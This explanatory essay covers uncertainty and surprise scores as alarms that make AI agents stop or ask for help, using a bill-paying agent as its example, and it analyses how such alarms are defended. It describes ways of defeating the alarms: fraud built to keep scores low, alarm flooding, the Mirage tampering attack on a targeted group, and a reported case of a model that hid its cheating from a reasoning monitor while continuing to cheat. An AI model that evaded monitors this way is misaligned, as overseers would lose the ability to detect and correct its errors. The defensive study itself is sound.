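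A household robot that asked a person for help whenever its Shannon surprise was high would keep asking for as long as the television was on, much like the agent that asks about every roll of a 1,000-sided die.

The way out is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For an agent that holds several hypotheses about its world, there is an exact formula:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each hypothesis + disagreement between hypotheses

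The agent's total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. It is measured as entropy, the average Shannon surprise that the agent expects. Suppose a television shows one of two pictures, and the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about it. If each picture has a 50 percent chance under both hypotheses, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If the first picture always appears under one hypothesis and the second always appears under the other, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, and a single look shows which hypothesis is right. The agent's prediction is 50-50 in both cases, so Shannon surprise is the same in both, but Bayesian surprise is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

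Residual information also stays at zero for a television whose pictures are all equally likely, as long as the agent predicts them that way. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its predictions improve instead of when they fail. Random pictures bring no lasting improvement, so the agent eventually stops watching. But measuring improvement takes a series of observations, so this method is too slow to stop a first bad payment.

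In practice, a large neural network can't list its hypotheses, so engineers often train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The networks may disagree about pure noise if they have too little data, which would keep the agent watching the television. They can also agree about things none of them has seen, even after training on a lot of familiar data. Li and colleagues showed this second problem in an approximate Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training data grew, its uncertainty about its parameters shrank, and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. A measure that stays low for random noise can therefore also stay low for unfamiliar inputs.

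The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the agent can model. If a foreign supplier sets its prices in euros, the dollar amounts will move with the exchange rate. That movement looks random to an agent that doesn't track exchange rates, but an agent that does can predict much of it and treat an invoice that departs from the rate as a warning. When an agent fails to learn a pattern, it can't be sure whether there is no pattern or whether it lacks the means to find it.

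### Novelty that changes nothing

A surprise can teach an agent something without giving it a reason to stop. If a supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent has a lot to learn about the new layout, so its Bayesian surprise is high. But it should still pay if the order, amount and account all check out. Similarly, the robots that succeeded in more than half of their altered block-sorting scenes often had no need to stop.

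For changes like these, Li and colleagues recommend building models that keep working rather than detectors that flag the change. The two aims can conflict. They trained one network to be unsure about a broad collection of outside images, which made it better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object. But its accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on pictures of familiar objects in an altered style or quality, which it should have recognized.

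An agent with explicit beliefs can check whether a surprise matters by working out what it would do under each explanation. For example, an invoice for $650 might be 3.5 standard deviations below the average. If the agent gives a 96 percent probability to a discount or a partial delivery, it doesn't need to know which is true, because paying is right in both cases. The remaining 4 percent is below the 7 percent at which asking the clerk becomes worthwhile. A new bank account does matter, even if the agent is 90 percent sure that it is genuine, because there is a 10 percent chance that the agent should not pay.

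This check would spare the clerk many pointless questions, but it covers only the explanations the agent has thought of. An owner could let it silence alarms about small, reversible payments and still send alarms about large ones to a person.

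## How the signal can be manipulated

The invoice agent pays or stops depending on its surprise score, so anyone with a stake in the payment has a reason to influence that score. A fraudster wants a fake bill to score low, or wants to trigger so many alarms that the clerk stops reading them. The business running the agent may want high scores. If it is short of cash, for example, it could set the agent to find an honest supplier's bills "uncertain" and leave them unpaid for months. The score can also shift unintentionally if the agent's training rewards completed payments and penalizes questions.

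### Harmful input that looks ordinary

An outsider who knows what the score measures can keep those measurements normal. If an agent pays bills and the score measures their amounts, the alarm threshold limits how much a fraudster can overcharge on each bill. But the fraudster can still change anything the score doesn't measure, such as the bank account that receives the payment.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defense, adversarial training, shows the classifier such altered pictures while it learns. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained this way also abstain at the right moments. The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and attacks that could change each color value by at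 most 3 percent of its range. They measured a classifier's uncertainty by the entropy of its label probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure of the label.

The table averages results over ordinary and attacked images. The last column is the share of all images that a program accepts but gets wrong, averaged over thresholds from accepting nothing to accepting everything.

| Training method | Correct labels | Accepted and wrong |
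|---|---|---|
| AT (basic adversarial training) | 68.1% | 7.85% |
| IKL-AT | 69.9% | 8.00% |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.3% | 7.68% |
| EV-AT (the new method) | 71.8% | 6.52% |

IKL-AT labels more images correctly than basic adversarial training but fails to flag slightly more mistakes, because it is worse at ranking its mistakes as uncertain. In one set of tests, three strong earlier methods could give answers for only 18 to 26 percent of attacked images while keeping errors at 5 percent.

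In evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. The proportions give the label probabilities, and the total measures the network's confidence in them. During training, the program searches for the small change to each image that shifts this evidence most, then penalizes the network for the shift. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack can change each amount of evidence by at most about 10 percent, it can change any label's probability by at most about 22 percent of its value. Training encourages the network to stay within the 10 percent limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

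EV-AT helps only modestly. In one typical setup, it still mislabeled 45 percent of attacked images. The tests covered only small images with tiny changes, and the attacks in the main comparison tried to cause wrong labels without also trying to keep uncertainty low. A fraudster can write an entirely new invoice and try to get it misclassified with low uncertainty.

### A threshold that adjusts to an opponent

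An owner can also leave the score alone and keep moving the threshold. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, built a system of this kind, ExAUL, for language models that answer questions. Its usual score is how well five sampled answers agree. For each question, it does the following:

1. It picks one of 1,000 possible thresholds at random, favoring those that have worked well.
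2. It gives the model's answer if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.
3. It receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any answer it gave.
4. It updates its preference for every threshold that would have led to the same response. If it answered with a score of 0.7, a thumbs-down counts against all thresholds up to 0.7.

The penalties amount to a version of Chow's rule. For a target error rate of 20 percent over 15,000 questions, the penalty is about 122 for a wrong answer and about 25 for an abstention, so abstaining has the lower expected penalty when the chance of error is above roughly 21 percent.

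The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each question after studying all earlier responses, as long as the opponent can't see the threshold for the current question. The error rate can exceed the target, but the excess shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. After 15,000 questions, the formula still allows about 10 more errors per 100 questions than the target, at 95 percent confidence.

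The system did much better in practice. An AI agent played the opponent against GPT-5.4. The agent first sent only hard questions, and the system responded by abstaining more. The agent then mixed hard questions on which the model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident, but the error rate stayed below the 20 percent target. In a less adversarial simulated conversation with a 10 percent target, the error rate was about 11 percent, compared with 19 percent without abstention.

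The guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so errors can be concentrated in one group. When Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions, error rates were 16 to 21 percent on the harder set and 5 to 7 percent on the easier one. With 80 percent of questions from the harder set, GPT-5.4's overall error rate reached 13.8 percent against a target of 10. An invoice agent could meet its overall target while getting most of one fraudster's bills wrong. The guarantee also requires honest feedback, and a fraudster whose fake bill gets paid won't report the mistake.

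The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system abstains. An opponent who can't cause errors can still cause abstentions, each of which may require a person's review. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues on a related attack, in which outsiders corrupt the training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback. A flood of alarms wears down the clerk's attention and can hide a harmful bill. An owner can limit the damage by grouping alarms by supplier, so that 500 strange bills from one source take up one place in the queue. Payments should also stay frozen when the queue is full, because otherwise an attacker could get paid by flooding it.

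### Operators who fake uncertainty

Rabanser and colleagues are mainly concerned about manipulation by the organization that runs the system. In their example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long, burdensome review so that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender appears cautious.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that a lender can always build such a model. Any standard neural network can be altered to treat one group differently, as long as upper and lower limits on the inputs define the group, as with an age range. The altered network adds any chosen amounts to the raw scores of the possible answers for people in the group, and gives exactly the same outputs as the original for everyone else. Raising the scores of wrong answers makes the network less confident. The proof adds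 neurons that detect whether an input is above the lower limit, whether it is below the upper limit, and whether both are true. Further neurons carry this last signal to the output.

Checking that the lender ran its network correctly isn't enough, because the lender can run the altered network correctly too. A proof that the lender trained the network honestly would help, but such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

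An attack called Mirage shows that the threat is practical. It retrains an existing model so that the probabilities for the chosen group are close to even, with the correct answer slightly ahead. Training continues as usual for all other cases. In the loan data, the target was 60 percent for the correct outcome and 40 percent for the other. The model still gets these applicants right, so an audit of its accuracy would not reveal the problem, but its confidence is low enough to trigger abstention.

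| Group made "uncertain" | Correct in this group, before and after | Average calibration error, before and after | Error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-improvement borrowers under 35 with credit scores below 600 | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Married people in professional jobs (predicting income) | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9 points |
| White men (predicting age from a photograph) | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 33 points |

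Calibration error gives the attack away, because a model that is 60 percent confident about people it gets right 94 percent of the time has a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidential Guardian is a way of checking this gap without making the lender reveal its model:

1. An auditor supplies reference cases with known answers that the lender hasn't seen.
2. The lender commits to one model, using cryptography that would expose any later substitution.
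3. For each reference case, the lender proves that its reported probabilities came from that model.
4. The lender sorts the cases by confidence and proves, for each level, whether the gap is below a public limit.
5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything more. They took 0.42 seconds per loan applicant on a laptop, or about an hour for 9,000 reference cases. The estimate for face photographs was 333 seconds each, or 18 days for the 4,741 in the test.

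An auditor needs to check each confidence level separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 1 to 3 percentage points, and the tampered loan and income models would both pass at the 3-point limit. Even the separate check understates the tampering, probably because the targeted applicants share a confidence level with applicants about whom the model is truly unsure. An auditor who suspects that a lender is targeting one group should measure the gap for that group alone.

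The audit also requires enough members of the targeted group among the reference cases, and detection gets worse as they become scarcer. The model must have been well calibrated before any tampering, because a poorly built model can fail the audit too. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. A lender can also make tampering harder to detect by using a milder setting. In the loan data, this reduced the error that reveals tampering from 11 points to 4, though it also made the targeted applicants harder to separate from everyone else. Finally, an applicant needs evidence that the model the auditor checked is the one that made the decision.

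The audit works only on scores that are meant as probabilities. A surprise score in standard deviations doesn't estimate how often the agent is wrong, so an auditor can't check it against the agent's actual error rate. For an invoice agent, the auditor could instead take past bills that proved correct and compare the share the alarm stopped for each supplier.

### When training discourages questions

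An agent can learn to stop asking because of how it is rewarded. In the clerk example, asking has a higher expected reward than acting alone when the agent's chance of error is above 7 percent. If the trainers notice only one mistake in ten, the average penalty for a mistake falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises to 25 percent. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know."

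Several researchers have changed the reward to correct for this. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) adds unanswerable math problems to training and gives a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those problems and 0 for any other answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards coding agents for asking useful questions and for covering the gaps in their information, and it includes a rule that blocks the strategy of never asking. Training on database tasks also improved the agents' questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

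*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the reply reduces the Shannon surprise of the correct final answer, measured by a separate model that doesn't change during training, so a pointless question earns little. But the agent earns this reward only when it asks a question, so the reward can't teach an agent that has stopped asking to start again.

Stating a penalty for asking in an agent's instructions has a much less predictable effect than training. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), all three models in one test kept consulting an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score, and some asked more often after the penalty increased. Because these models asked too often, a small penalty may not stop an agent from asking or make it ask sensibly.

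### The dark room problem

Rewarding an agent for low surprise is riskier than penalizing it for asking questions, because the agent may avoid situations that would teach it something. This concern comes from a debate about the brain over Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep their surprise low over the long run. Free energy is an upper limit on Shannon surprise. Critics reply that such an animal would find a dark, unchanging room and never leave.

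The main answer in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is that surprise depends on what an animal expects. Suppose an animal expects to be in darkness 1 percent of the time. Each dark moment then has a surprise of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for a light one, so the animal leaves the dark. A cave animal with the opposite expectations stays. Thornton objects that if a theorist may assume any expectations at all, the principle becomes true by definition.

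The dispute revived in 2020. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that animals predict optimistically, for example that they will be well fed, and act to make those predictions true. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that a prediction is optimistic only if the animal wants the outcome, which brings back the desires the theory was meant to replace. They add that people also make pessimistic predictions, and that someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it. The theory seems to imply that this person should instead drink more to make the prediction true.

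Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an animal that minimizes surprise over a long period should explore now, because what it learns will make later events less surprising. Their mathematics includes a term that rewards expected information. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the period is, and that people reread favorite poems even though they have little left to learn from them.

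In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents only for reaching states that looked familiar from the current run. In unstable environments, the agents learned useful skills, including clearing rows in Tetris and keeping a simulated humanoid from falling. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put an agent rewarded for low surprise in a maze where nothing moved, and it stood still. In an environment with moving butterflies, it caught them, which made the scene more predictable. An agent rewarded for high surprise solved the maze and left the butterflies alone.

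Dark-room behavior does occur in artificial agents, but it depends on their surroundings and on whether their expectations are fixed. The game agents kept updating their expectations, so a motionless maze became less surprising the longer they stayed, while the animal that always expects light would never settle in the dark. An invoice agent rewarded for low surprise could behave like either game agent, by processing invoices only from the supplier whose bills never vary or by pressing every supplier to bill a fixed amount. None of the game agents could ask a person for help, so these experiments don't show whether such a reward also discourages agents from asking questions.

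One remedy is to reward the agent directly for gaining information. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent with an adjustable setting for how strongly the information it expects to gain affects its choices, which can make it seek out what it hasn't learned.

### Training against the alarm

If an alarm lowers an agent's reward during training, the agent can avoid the penalty equally well by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that don't set off the alarm. Mirage shows that training can change a model's confidence in chosen cases while leaving its answers almost unchanged. That training was designed to increase uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that agents will learn to show too little uncertainty on their own.

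Closer evidence comes from monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed cheating on coding tasks, it eventually stopped revealing the cheating but kept doing it. It is reasonable to infer that an agent would learn to evade a surprise score in the same way, but this result does not show it directly.

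An owner can create the same pressure without formally training the agent. Someone who tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest alarms may be choosing the safest version or the one whose mistakes look most ordinary.

### Protecting the signal

| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the score outside the agent | An agent that misreports its own confidence | Harmful input that looks ordinary |
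| Never train or select the agent on the score | Learned evasion | Outsiders and dishonest operators |
| Check the score against fixed reference data | Faked uncertainty and slow drift | Groups and situations missing from the data |
| Add triggers that don't depend on surprise | Ordinary-looking fraud and agents that stop asking | Problems that no rule or spot check reaches |

An agent can still influence a score computed outside it if it supplies the inputs. The monitor should therefore read the supplier's original file and the bank's log rather than the agent's summary of them. If the operator is under suspicion, someone else has to run the check.

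An agent can still learn to be cautious if its owner keeps the score out of training. EV-AT trains a network's uncertainty directly, but it uses examples with known answers, so the training penalizes confident mistakes. The danger is in rewarding low scores regardless of whether the agent was right. An owner who wants to train an agent to ask for help, as Plaut recommends, can use one score for training and reserve a different one for the alarm. This gives less protection the more closely the two scores are related.

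Reference data protects the signal only if the agent and its operator can't tailor their behavior to it. The auditor should therefore keep some cases secret and include every group that someone might want to exclude. Using the same cases each time also reveals when the agent has changed, which might otherwise look like an improvement because there are fewer alarms.

Rules, such as requiring approval for any new bank account, work no matter how ordinary a bill looks. Random checks cover some of what the rules miss. If the clerk examines 5 percent of the invoices that raised no alarm, a fraudster who sends 20 fake bills has a 36 percent chance of avoiding every check. With 1,000 invoices a month, the clerk makes about 50 checks, which at 2 each cost as much as a single mistake. The checks also show the owner how often the agent is wrong when its surprise score is low, which the alarm alone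 can't show.
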